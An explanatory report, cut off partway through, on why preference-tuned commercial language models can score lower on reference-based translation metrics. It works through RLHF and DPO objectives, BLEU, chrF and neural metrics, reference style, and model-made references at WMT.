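# Why preference-tuned commercial language models can score lower on reference-based translation metrics

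## The claim, and what preference tuning and translation metrics are

Researchers who build machine translation systems usually compare them with automatic metrics. Many of these metrics score a system's output by its similarity to a reference, which is a translation of the same text, usually made by a person. General-purpose commercial language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, can also translate. Their developers put them through an extra stage of training called preference tuning, in which the model learns to produce outputs that people prefer. Their translations often read well but sometimes score lower than another system's. A common explanation is that preference tuning changed the style of the output, and that this lowered the score without making the translation worse.

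*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) appears to contain such a case. It reports scores for several systems translating into Czech, including GPT-4, Google Translate and the winner of the competition at WMT, the main annual machine translation conference. BLEU counts the words and word sequences that an output shares with the reference. COMET-22 is a neural network that also uses the reference, and KIWI-XXL is a neural network that does not.

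| Translation into Czech | BLEU | COMET-22 | KIWI-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT winner | 45.92 | 91.86 | 87.27 |
| Google Translate | 48.10 | 91.28 | 82.80 |
| GPT-4 | 33.74 | 90.81 | 85.35 |
| The human reference itself | – | – | 81.83 |

GPT-4 scores more than 14 points below Google Translate on BLEU and less than half a point below it on COMET-22, but it scores higher on KIWI-XXL. If KIWI-XXL is right, someone choosing by BLEU alone would pick the wrong system. But KIWI-XXL also ranks the human reference last, which could mean that the reference is mediocre or that the metric has a quirk. The WMT winner beats GPT-4 on all three metrics, so a translation with a lower BLEU score can also score lower on the other metrics. We can't tell from these scores whether GPT-4's wording came from preference tuning, because GPT-4 differs from Google Translate in many other ways.

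The usual explanation is really four claims in a row:

1. Preference tuning changes the wording of the model's translations.
2. The new wording is further from the reference than the old wording was.
3. The metric lowers the score because of that distance.
4. The translation is no worse than before.

Any of them can fail while the others hold. Tuning might make a model chattier in conversation without changing its translations. It might also change the wording of translations in a way that brings them closer to the reference. Scores might barely change under a metric that handles paraphrase well. Or the tuned model might drop a clause from the source, in which case the lower score is correct.

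### What preference tuning optimizes

Developers first pretrain a network on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The best public account from a commercial developer of the training that follows is still from 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors.

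First came supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 training prompts. Then the contractors ranked sets of four to nine model outputs for the same prompt, across 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, on the rankings. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training fits these numbers so that the gap between two responses gives the odds that a person would prefer one to the other:

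$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the last stage, the SFT model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the SFT model so that its answers scored higher. Training a reward model on human rankings and then using it for reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

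Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, give the standard objective for that last stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\Big[\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

The prompt is $x$ (say, a request to translate a paragraph into Czech), the response is $y$, and $\pi$ is the model in training. The first term is the expected reward, which favors responses that the reward model scores highly. The second term penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different responses have drifted from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The penalty keeps the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward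 model and preserves some variety in its responses. Without it, the model would maximize the objective by giving the single highest-scoring response every time.

(The "ref" in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is an unlucky abbreviation here. It stands for "reference policy", meaning the starting model, and has nothing to do with a reference translation.)

The objective has an exact solution, which makes it easy to see how wording can shift while meaning stays put:

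$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

A slight preference among raters can reverse a model's usual choice of words. As an invented example, suppose two translations of a sentence mean the same thing, and the starting model is twice as likely to produce the one that matches the reference. If the reward model scores the other one 0.2 higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, tuning multiplies the relative odds of that other version by $e^{2}$, about 7.4. The tuned model is then almost four times as likely to produce it as the one that matches the reference.

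The objective has no term for closeness to a reference translation, so it doesn't directly favor the closer of two wordings that raters like equally. The reward model's inputs are the prompt and the response, and the KL penalty compares the model with an earlier version of itself. Training can still favor closeness indirectly. Raters may like the phrasing a professional translator would choose. If SFT included human translations, the starting model will have picked up their habits, and the KL penalty will partly preserve them.

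Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, again measured against the starting model. A developer could use DPO to reward closeness to reference translations by making those translations the preferred responses. *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024) includes this setup among its experiments, but those experiments tune a model for translation rather than as a general assistant. InstructGPT's data was over 96% English, and OpenAI's breakdown of its prompts by use has no translation category.

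In general-purpose tuning, raters mostly judge text other than translations. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's ratings of AI responses with features of the text, holding the prompt, the model and the response's position constant. Length had the strongest association with ratings: an increase of one standard deviation was associated with 5.56 more rating points. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. These are correlations, and longer answers may have rated higher because they contain more content. Still, training a model on such ratings could make it wordier and more heavily formatted. Only experiments on translation can show how much of this effect carries over to translations, where the source text fixes most of the content.

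### Accuracy, naturalness and closeness to the reference

Arguments about these scores are most likely to go wrong when people use "quality" to mean several properties at once. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) distinguishes accuracy (preserving the meaning of the source) from naturalness (reading as natural expression in the target language). Closeness to the reference is a third property, which readers cannot judge without seeing the reference.

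Take the Spanish sentence *Me quedé sin palabras*, and suppose the reference is "I was lost for words."

| Output | Accurate? | Natural? | Words of the reference it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was speechless. | Yes | Yes | 2 of 5 |
| I was left without words. | Yes | Less so | 3 of 5 |
| I was never lost for words. | No | Yes | 5 of 5 |

The worst of the three translations contains every word of the reference, but the example is contrived. Over a whole test set, accurate translations do tend to share more words with the reference than inaccurate ones, which is why counting shared words has worked as a measure of quality. It becomes less reliable when two systems are both mostly accurate but word things differently.

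### The metrics

BLEU and chrF are lexical metrics, which count the words or characters that the output shares with the reference. Neural metrics such as COMET-22 use a network trained on human quality ratings to score the output from the source, the output and the reference. Reference-free metrics such as CometKiwi, also called quality estimation, do the same with only the source and the output. A model judge is a general language model prompted to rate or compare translations, with or without a reference. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in both ways to give scores out of 100, alongside COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22.

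All of these rely on human annotators. Under the MQM protocol, annotators mark errors in the text and a formula turns them into a score, while under ESA, annotators mark errors and also give an overall score. The field treats human evaluation as authoritative. When Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) released automatic rankings for that year's competition in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, they warned that the rankings might be biased and that the human results would replace them.

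Lexical metrics, which measure overlap with a reference translation, have the worst reputation. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Japanese and English, cites a 2022 WMT comparison that found they correlate poorly with human ratings. *M-GATE* (2026), another benchmark paper, says that learned metrics that need a reference also penalize valid paraphrases. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) used various metrics as the training signal for a translation model and found that COMET worked less well than the reference-free metrics. The paper suggests that this is because a reference-based metric gives high scores only to outputs that resemble the reference.

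*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) shows how scores can fall when wording is changed deliberately, without any tuning. The researchers added instructions to the translation prompt to tailor the output to an audience and a purpose. Across five languages, chrF++ (a variant of chrF) fell by 3.7 to 11.1 points and the neural metric XCOMET-XL fell by 0.014 to 0.049, while scores from a language model judge rose. The judge and XCOMET-XL disagreed most often on conversation and social media posts, in 21% to 50% of cases, compared with roughly 10% for formal text. The researchers noticed that the references were rather formal, and that XCOMET-XL gave lower scores to translations that were better but more casual. This is decent evidence that style alone can change a score, but the evidence that the translations improved comes mainly from a language model's ratings.

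*A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) includes human ratings and comes closest to showing the whole claim on a small scale. It added preference learning to a translation model built on Vicuna, an open language model. BLEU fell for English to German and for Chinese to English, while both COMET and human evaluation indicated improvement. COMET also uses the reference, so the drop depended on which reference-based metric was used.

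The pattern does not always hold. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) compared a model trained by SFT to imitate references with one trained by reinforcement learning on a reward for meaning. On translation, the SFT model had a much higher BLEU score, 0.60 against 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper describes the reinforcement-learned model's quality as competitive, but the model judge preferred the SFT translations in 59.2% of cases and the reinforcement-learned model's in 33.5%. On the paper's other task, where many different outputs are valid, the reinforcement-learned model again had the lower overlap score, but the judge preferred its outputs, 51.2% to 35.1%. The drop in overlap score was therefore not enough to tell which model the judge preferred.

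### Two meanings of "style alignment"

The phrase "style alignment" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. In this report, it means the shift in wording, tone and format that preference tuning gives to a model's output. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, use it to mean preserving the source's politeness, intimacy or formality in translation, so that a message meant politely in English also comes across as polite in Japanese. A model can be strongly style-aligned in the first sense but poorly aligned in the second. For example, if tuning taught it to translate everything in the same pleasant, even register, an angry complaint would come out mild.

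### What the makers disclose

The direct test of the explanation would be to compare translations of the same texts by a commercial model before and after preference tuning, and to check the tuning data for what the raters rewarded. Outsiders can rarely do any of this. Anthropic writes in its notice on model training that human reviewers evaluate several responses to a prompt on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, but it does not give the languages, the share of translation prompts or the instructions to reviewers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), prepared under the EU's AI Act, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of training text and describes it as multilingual, with strong English coverage. It gives no specifics on preference data or translation.

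Legal pressure has done little to change this. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to post a summary of their training data, but the law firm Goodwin found in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had named a specific dataset in response. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, one of which covers the instructions a company gives to the people who produce its training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least.

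Researchers therefore mostly use open models, or research models they have tuned themselves, to test whether tuning causes the drop, because they can control the data and score the same model before and after tuning. InstructGPT is a partial exception, since OpenAI published before-and-after results that include a translation benchmark. For today's commercial models, the causal claim is an inference from those experiments, and its reliability depends on how closely the tuning in the experiments resembles the companies' undisclosed tuning.

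## How a change of wording lowers a reference-based score

If tuning changes the wording of a model's translations but not their meaning, whether the score falls depends on how the metric scores distance from the reference and on whose wording the reference contains. *Bleu* (Papineni et al., 2002) starts from the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, and lexical metrics apply that idea almost literally.

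### BLEU and chrF

To calculate BLEU, a program lists every run of one, two, three and four consecutive words in the output. These runs are called n-grams. For each length $n$, the program finds the precision $p_n$, which is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It clips the counts, so an output with four copies of "not" gets only one match if the reference has one "not". *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) gives the rest of the formula, here with the usual settings:

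$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac14\log p_n\Big),\qquad \mathrm{BP}=\min\big(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\big)$$

The exponential part is the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. One very low precision lowers a geometric mean much more than it would lower an ordinary average. BP is the brevity penalty, where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference. It lowers the score only when the output is shorter than the reference, and an output that is 10% too short loses about a tenth of its score. Extra words need no separate penalty because they add unmatched n-grams, which lower the precisions.

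In this invented example, the reference is "I am paid decently , but not extravagantly ." The punctuation has spaces around it because BLEU counts each mark as a word.

| Output | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My pay is decent , but not extravagant . (faithful) | 4/9 | 2/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 19 | 61 |
| I am paid decently , but not regularly . (wrong) | 8/9 | 6/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 75 | 65 |

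The faithful translation shares no four-word run with the reference, so $p_4$ is zero, which would make the whole score zero. The standard tool, sacreBLEU, avoids this by smoothing: by default it counts the first zero as half a match, the next as a quarter, and so on. Here 0/6 becomes 1/12, and the score is

$$\Big(\tfrac49\cdot\tfrac28\cdot\tfrac17\cdot\tfrac1{12}\Big)^{1/4}\approx 0.19,$$

or 19 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The translation that gets the meaning wrong scores almost four times as much. Nothing in the formula separates a synonym from a mistake.

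The score also depends on where the changes fall. A 20-word sentence has 17 four-word runs. One wrong word stops at most four of them from matching the reference, while four harmless, evenly spaced synonyms can stop 16. A shift in a model's style can therefore lower the score more than a serious mistake does, because the shift tends to change a word or two in every clause, while the mistake can be a single word.

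chrF compares runs of characters instead of runs of words. It combines precision with recall, which is the share of the reference's character runs that also occur in the output:

$$\mathrm{chrF}_\beta=(1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\mathrm{chrP}\cdot \mathrm{chrR}}{\beta^2\,\mathrm{chrP}+\mathrm{chrR}}$$

chrP and chrR are the precision and the recall, averaged over runs of different lengths. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, used the default settings, which are runs of one to six characters, spaces ignored, and $\beta=2$, which gives recall more weight than precision. With these settings the faithful translation above scores 61 and the wrong one 65. The order is still wrong, but the gap has shrunk from 56 points to 4, because "decent" is most of "decently" and "extravagant" is most of "extravagantly". A paraphrase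 built from unrelated words, such as "The salary is fine, though nothing lavish", would get much less help from chrF.

BLEU scores also depend on how a program splits text into words. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found differences of up to 1.8 points between common configurations, mainly because people split and normalized the reference differently. Post released sacreBLEU to fix this. A gap of about a point between scores from two papers may therefore come entirely from how the scores were computed.

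### When averaging helps

A single sentence is an unfair test of BLEU, which *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) describes as a corpus-level metric that people often also use on single segments. On a whole test set, BLEU adds up the matches from all the sentences before dividing, so one sentence without a four-word match lowers the score only slightly.

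A large test set averages out random differences in wording, but not a system's consistent tendency to word things differently from the reference. Suppose two systems faithfully translate thousands of sentences like the one above, each time either matching the reference exactly or paraphrasing it as in the example. If both match the reference in half of the sentences, both score about 60, even if they match it in different sentences. If one of them favours the paraphrase and matches the reference only 40% of the time, it scores about 52. Adding more sentences won't close that gap, but will make it more statistically significant.

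Preference tuning can easily create habits of wording because it shifts similar choices in the same direction each time they come up, so these effects are unlikely to cancel out across sentences. A significance test doesn't solve this problem, because it only checks whether the difference in scores could come from the chance selection of sentences.

Researchers knew about this problem long before people used chatbots for translation. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, cite earlier findings that automatic scores agree better with human judgments when the systems being compared are of a similar kind. Rule-based systems, for example, could lose points for less common translations that were fluent and accurate. BLEU is much more reliable for comparing two versions of one system that use similar wording than for comparing a commercial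 chatbot with a dedicated translation engine.

### BERTScore, COMET-22 and MetricX

Neural metrics compare vectors instead of matching words. A vector is a list of numbers that a network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors.

BERTScore is the simplest of them. A pretrained network gives each word a vector that depends on the words around it. The metric then pairs every output word with the most similar word in the reference, and every reference word with the most similar word in the output. If the output's word vectors are $o_1,\dots,o_m$ and the reference's are $w_1,\dots,w_k$, then

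$$P=\frac1m\sum_{i}\max_j\cos(o_i,w_j),\qquad R=\frac1k\sum_{j}\max_i\cos(o_i,w_j)$$

and the final score is usually F1, the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R$. In the example, "pay" no longer counts as a complete miss, because its vector resembles that of "paid". But BERTScore is still a measure of similarity to the reference, and an output gets the highest possible score by copying it. "I am paid decently, but not regularly" copies nearly all of it, and even "regularly" is an adverb in the right place. BERTScore would probably still prefer the wrong translation, though by a much smaller margin than BLEU.

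COMET-22 turns the source, the output and the reference into one vector each. A second network uses these vectors, along with the differences and products between them, to predict the rating a person would give. Through training on human ratings, the metric can learn that some kinds of distance from the reference matter little, so it does not have to treat similarity as quality. Because it also uses the source, it could in principle detect that "regularly" has no basis there and that "my pay is decent" does.

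MetricX, a family of metrics from Google, also learns from human ratings, but its network takes the texts together as one input, so it can compare them word by word. Its scores estimate the amount of error on a scale from 0 to 25, where lower is better. Some versions work with or without a reference, so anyone interpreting a MetricX score needs to know which version produced it. The 2025 entry, built on Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, apparently doesn't use a reference, according to Lavie and colleagues' overview.

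This helps explain why GPT-4's gap to Google Translate in Czech was large on BLEU and small on COMET-22. Part of that contrast comes from the scales, though. Decent systems get similar COMET-22 scores, so a half-point difference means more on COMET-22 than on BLEU.

A trained metric can still favour translations worded like the reference. COMET-22 was trained mostly on ratings of systems from WMT 2017 to 2019. Those systems made more mistakes than today's, so a large distance from the reference was probably a good sign of an error, and training would have rewarded the network for treating it as one. The network would have learned less from these ratings about systems that translate accurately but phrase everything differently.

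Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *When the Gold Standard Isn’t Necessarily Standard*, tested the pull with social media posts. They used four datasets whose translators had followed different rules. The translators of RoCS-MT cleaned up slang, stretched words and odd capitals. Those of FooTweets, a set of football tweets, kept the stretched words and the capitals, and those of PFSMB kept the most non-standard language of all. The researchers then put each dataset's rules into the prompts of several open models and scored the results. These are the scores for Google's Gemma 2 9B:

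| Test set and prompt | COMET-22 | CometKiwi (no reference) |
|---|---|---|
| RoCS-MT, no rules | 76.36 | 77.89 |
| RoCS-MT, PFSMB's informal rules | 74.54 | 77.06 |
| FooTweets, no rules | 83.22 | 79.41 |
| FooTweets, RoCS-MT's tidy rules | 84.92 | 79.97 |
| FooTweets, PFSMB's informal rules | 86.20 | 78.81 |

The same instruction to keep the informal style lowered COMET-22 on the dataset with tidy references and raised it by 3 points on FooTweets, where the references are informal. CometKiwi, which doesn't use references, fell on both. Style doesn't explain the whole rise on FooTweets, because even the tidy rules raised COMET-22 by 1.7 points there. But the informal rules raised it further while CometKiwi fell, which is hard to explain unless the output matched the informal references more closely.

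A metric that favors the reference's style is useful when the client wants that style, but it becomes a problem when someone reads the score as a measure of accuracy. Nishimwe and colleagues also asked annotators which of two translations followed the dataset's rules better, and on PFSMB, COMET-22's scores matched their judgments more than CometKiwi's did.

### References have a style too

A reference translation is one translator's choice among many possible wordings. Translators often follow the source phrase by phrase, so the translation keeps traces of the source's word order and vocabulary. This is one form of translationese. If most references have this trait, a system that shares it will score higher than an equally accurate system that translates more freely.

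Freitag and colleagues tested this by keeping the systems fixed and changing the reference. They used 22 systems' translations of 1,997 news sentences from English to German, produced for WMT in 2019, and the human ratings from that competition. They commissioned a second set of reference translations from ten professional linguists, then had other linguists paraphrase both the new and the original references. In a trial with 100 sentences, the paraphrases barely differed from the originals, so the researchers told the linguists to change as much as possible without changing the meaning, and to write their version without looking at the original.

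One source sentence was the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle." The standard German translation keeps the order of the English, while one paraphrase begins with the problems in Harlem's churches and then says that they make the bells fall silent. Over the whole set, the paraphrased references followed the English order less closely.

BLEU's ranking of the 22 systems agreed with the human ranking at 0.72 on Kendall's $\tau$ with the original reference, and at 0.79 with the paraphrase of that reference. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The 22 systems form 231 pairs, so BLEU went from getting about 32 pairs wrong to about 24. This gain is more significant than its size suggests, because many of the pairs match a good system with a bad one and are easy to order.

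The effect was clearer among the seven best systems. Against the original reference, Facebook's system came sixth on BLEU, with 43.6, and Microsoft Research Asia's came first, with 46.0. People rated Facebook's best and Microsoft Research Asia's fourth. Against the paraphrased reference, all the scores fell to between 13 and 15, but the order of the systems matched the human ranking, apart from two ties.

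The researchers also looked at which four-word sequences matched most often. When Facebook's system was scored against the original reference, the most frequent match was the German for ", he said .", which occurred 28 times. Against the paraphrased reference, the top matches were names and facts, such as "from Christine Blasey Ford" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake". There were far fewer of these matches, but they had more to do with whether the system had translated the sentence's meaning correctly.

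The test most relevant to preference tuning used three systems the researchers built. The first was trained only on translated text. The second added automatic post-editing, which rewrites the output to sound more natural. The third added back-translation, which uses extra text originally written in German.

| | Translated text only | With post-editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (0–100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
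| BLEU, original reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

People preferred both of the more natural systems, yet BLEU with the original reference scored them below the plain one, by almost 5 points for post-editing. People suspect the same pattern in preference-tuned models. BLEU with the paraphrased reference ranks the three systems correctly, but by margins of only 0.2 points, and a random ranking would be correct one time in six. The large error with the original reference is therefore stronger evidence than the correct ranking with the paraphrased one.

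The choice of reference still matters with better metrics. Switching to the paraphrased reference raised agreement with human judgments from 0.74 to 0.78 for chrF and from 0.78 to 0.82 for BERTScore. The gains were larger on the 2018 competition's data, from 0.75 to 0.91 for BLEU and from 0.80 to 0.90 for BERTScore. BERTScore is supposed to handle paraphrase, so its improvement suggests that it had also been giving higher scores to systems that shared the reference's style. Agreement did not improve on the 2019 data for TER, a metric that counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference.

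Raters gave the original reference 85.3 out of 100 for preserving the meaning and its paraphrase 81.8, yet scoring against the paraphrase ranked the systems better. The researchers suspect that part of the gap in ratings arose because a translation that follows the source's word order is easier to check. If so, human ratings may also slightly favour literal translation.

The study shows that a reference's style can keep a real improvement from showing up in the score, but it tested only one language direction and systems that predate chatbots and had no preference tuning. Whether the same happens with today's commercial models depends on how literally they translate.

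### Using several references

One remedy is to use more than one reference, since BLEU then counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any of them. Adding "The pay is decent , though not lavish ." to the earlier example raises the faithful translation's score from 19 to 43, while the wrong translation's score stays at 75. The second reference helps a lot because it shares "pay is decent" with the faithful translation. A second reference that also used "I am paid decently" would have hardly raised the score.

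Freitag and colleagues found that BLEU with both standard references reached a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.75. Adding two paraphrased references left it at 0.75, because the standard references are worded in similar ways and supply most of the matches when they are in the pool. A single paraphrased reference used alone reached 0.79. Using the better-rated of the two standard translations for each sentence reached 0.78, which was also better than pooling them. So having more references is not enough, and they have to differ in style. For social media text, Nishimwe and colleagues recommend references at several levels of formality if all styles should count equally.

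*REBEAL* (2026) describes another correction, RESUME, which subtracts a baseline for the reference so that a translation better than the reference can get a fair score. Researchers have also tried dropping references. According to *REBEAL*, both approaches reduce the bias somewhat, but neither has consistently beaten ordinary reference-based evaluation.

### When a model writes the reference

Human references are expensive, so some researchers use a language model's output instead. This clearly shows that scores depend on the choice of reference, because the model that wrote the reference would be compared with its own output and get a perfect score.

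In *Building Large-Scale English—Romanian Literary Translation Resources with Open Models*, Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues (2026) had 13 systems translate English fables into Romanian and used a model judge to rate the results. OpenAI's o3, which they call GPT-o3, came first, so they used it to translate 15,000 fables. They then trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 on those translations and scored the models against GPT-o3's wording. Here, BLEU runs from 0 to 1 and the judge's average from 1 to 5.

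| Model | BLEU against GPT-o3 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|
| TF2-1B-distilled (trained on the fables) | 0.218 | 3.73 |
| TF2-12B (trained on the fables) | 0.093 | 4.83 |
| Gemma 3 4B, untuned | 0.101 | 3.81 |
| Gemma 3 1B, untuned | 0.079 | 2.02 |
| Gemma 3 12B, untuned | 0.021 | 4.43 |

A tiny model has the highest BLEU score, but the judge rated it more than a point below TF2-12B. Among the untuned models, the 12B model has the best rating and the lowest BLEU. The paper attributes this to larger models paraphrasing more, and it treats BLEU only as a check on consistency with the chosen reference.

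That explanation may be right but is probably incomplete. One compressed version of the 4B model scored 0.129 at one randomness setting and 0.050 at another, while the judge's rating barely changed (4.74 and 4.69). A change of style alone should not halve the score. Something else, such as the length or layout of the output, may have contributed. The quality ratings also come mostly from GPT-o3-mini, which is related to the model that wrote the references. An unrelated judge, Grok-3-mini, also rated GPT-o3 above two versions of TF2-12B. A Romanian reader who compared GPT-o3, TF2-12B and untuned Gemma 3 12B on 40 fables also put GPT-o3 ahead of TF2-12B. Neither evaluated the small model with the highest BLEU.

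*Beyond the Cloud* (Sandrini, 2025) gives a cleaner comparison because it scores the same translations against two model-made references. Sandrini asked ChatGPT, Gemini and three open models to translate a restaurant's web page from German into Italian as inviting marketing copy. The table gives the scores with ChatGPT's version as the reference, then with Gemini's.

| System | BLEU, ChatGPT as reference | BLEU, Gemini as reference | COMET, ChatGPT as reference | COMET, Gemini as reference |
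|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.52 | 14.82 | 80.91 | 67.15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 33.23 | 23.77 | 78.06 | 79.79 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31.54 | 15.28 | 79.32 | 65.66 |
| Gemini | 14.69 | – | 72.79 | – |
| ChatGPT | – | 14.69 | – | 75.87 |

With ChatGPT's text as the reference, Llama 3 comes first on both metrics and Gemini comes last. When the same translations are scored against Gemini's text, Gemma 2 comes first on both metrics and ChatGPT has the lowest BLEU. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 switch order even on COMET, where Llama 3 loses almost 14 points and Gemma 2 gains almost 2. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, and Sandrini suggests that similar training data made their wording similar.

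This is one short page of text, so the exact numbers mean little. Marketing copy also leaves room for free translation. When asked simply to translate the same page, ChatGPT and Gemini produced much more similar texts, scoring about 44 BLEU against each other. Even then, on one of the platforms Sandrini tested, both Gemma 2 and Mixtral scored above ChatGPT when Gemini's text was the reference. Someone who treated these scores as a measure of quality would conclude that two free models running on a desktop computer translate better than ChatGPT.

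*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) describes a more general version of the problem. Each model has its own characteristic phrasing, so a model has an advantage on test material it wrote. The paper finds these patterns minimal in languages with plenty of training data. In languages with little data, models reuse a narrow set of phrases, and the bias grows. Human references are also hardest to get in those languages.

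### The references at WMT in 2026

WMT, the field's main competition, now uses some model-made references. Lavie and colleagues report that professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 of the 16 language pairs in the 2025 metrics task. The organizers of WMT26 (2026) instead encouraged translators to correct machine drafts, known as post-editing, and left many language pairs without any human reference. The references they supplied for the metrics task were either post-edited or automatically generated and selected.

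Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026, *In the Blind*) made automatic references, which they call pseudo-references, for ten language pairs that had no human reference and for six others. Seven models translated 3,277 documents with up to five prompts, which gave 26 combinations of model and prompt. Three reference-free metrics scored every candidate, and a selection program picked one translation per document. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then edited the chosen translation where needed.

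In this process, the reference-free metrics ranked fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations. The human evaluation came out after the team had finished, and it showed that the pseudo-references varied in quality. Where the selection program had kept a frontier model's translation, the pseudo-reference was about as good as the output of the strongest competing systems. Where it had not, the pseudo-reference was up to 17 points worse on the 100-point ESA scale, which is about half the distance between "flawed" (33) and "good" (66) in the 2025 guidance for annotators. A system's output can therefore differ greatly from such a reference because it is a better translation.

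These references probably favor systems similar to the ones that produced them. A translator who corrects a draft will mostly leave acceptable phrases alone, so the system that wrote the draft will match the reference more often than an equally good system would. Pseudo-references may also favor output in the style of the seven models or of GPT-5.5. Selecting them with metrics adds another bias. Kocmi and colleagues warned in 2025 that automatic scores can favor systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate translations, and a reference chosen the same way could favor those systems further.

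If a frontier chat model wrote the reference, the usual explanation could reverse for preference-tuned commercial models. The model that wrote the reference has almost certainly been preference-tuned itself, so the same shift in style could bring another tuned model's output closer to it. A dedicated translation system that writes like a human translator might then lose points for its style. This is a prediction based on how the references were made. Scoring the same outputs against both human references and pseudo-references would be an easy way to test it.

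WMT26 used human evaluators rather than these references to decide which translation system won, and the organizers published no preliminary automatic ranking. The references matter more for the metrics task, where the planned baselines include BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and COMET-22, and for anyone who reuses the test set later. The WMT26 data file gives every reference in a language pair the same label, either "human", "postedit" or "pseudo". Anyone with a low score on this test set should check that label before drawing conclusions about the system's style.

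## Low scores that have nothing to do with style

A good translation can score badly because of the text around it or how someone ran the metric. Other low scores mean that the translation is bad. All of these can look like a style effect if you check only the score, but many are obvious once you open the output file.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the reference is "The shop is closed on Monday because of the holiday." and a model produces exactly that translation. The last three rows show what happens if one thing then goes wrong.

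| Output | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100 | 100 |
| Exact match, then "Note: I have kept the tone informal." | 51 | 87 |
| Exact match, with "Monday" in markdown bold | 50 | 86 |
| Cut off after "Monday" | 43 | 56 |

BLEU counts the note as nine extra words, including punctuation, none of which match the reference. Single-word precision falls from 11/11 to 11/20 and four-word precision from 8/8 to 8/17. Removing the note brings the score back to 100. chrF falls less because it favors recall and the output still contains the whole reference. Bold type lowers BLEU just as much as the note does, because its four asterisks count as words and break up the sequences around "Monday". Deleting them also restores the full score. The cut-off sentence's low score is accurate, because half the meaning is missing.

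If 5% of the sentences in a test set like this one ended with that note, BLEU would fall by about 5%, or 1.6 points for a system that would otherwise score 35. If the note ran to 100 words, the loss would be about 12 points, because BLEU pools the words of the whole test set. COMET-22 averages segment scores, so a long note can lower only the score of its own segment. A handful of very long answers can therefore produce a large BLEU gap and a small COMET gap, which is also what a style effect looks like.

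The quickest test is the ratio of output length to reference length, which sacreBLEU prints next to the score. A ratio well above 1 suggests added text, and one well below 1 suggests missing text. Sorting the segments by this ratio and reading those at both ends will usually show which problem the output has.

### Notes, alternatives and refusals

*On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters in practice, using translations that eight general-purpose models produced for WMT's 2024 competition in eight language pairs. The researchers used Gemini-1.5-Pro to flag outputs that contained a refusal, several translations or commentary. A manual check found that about 90% of its flags were correct.

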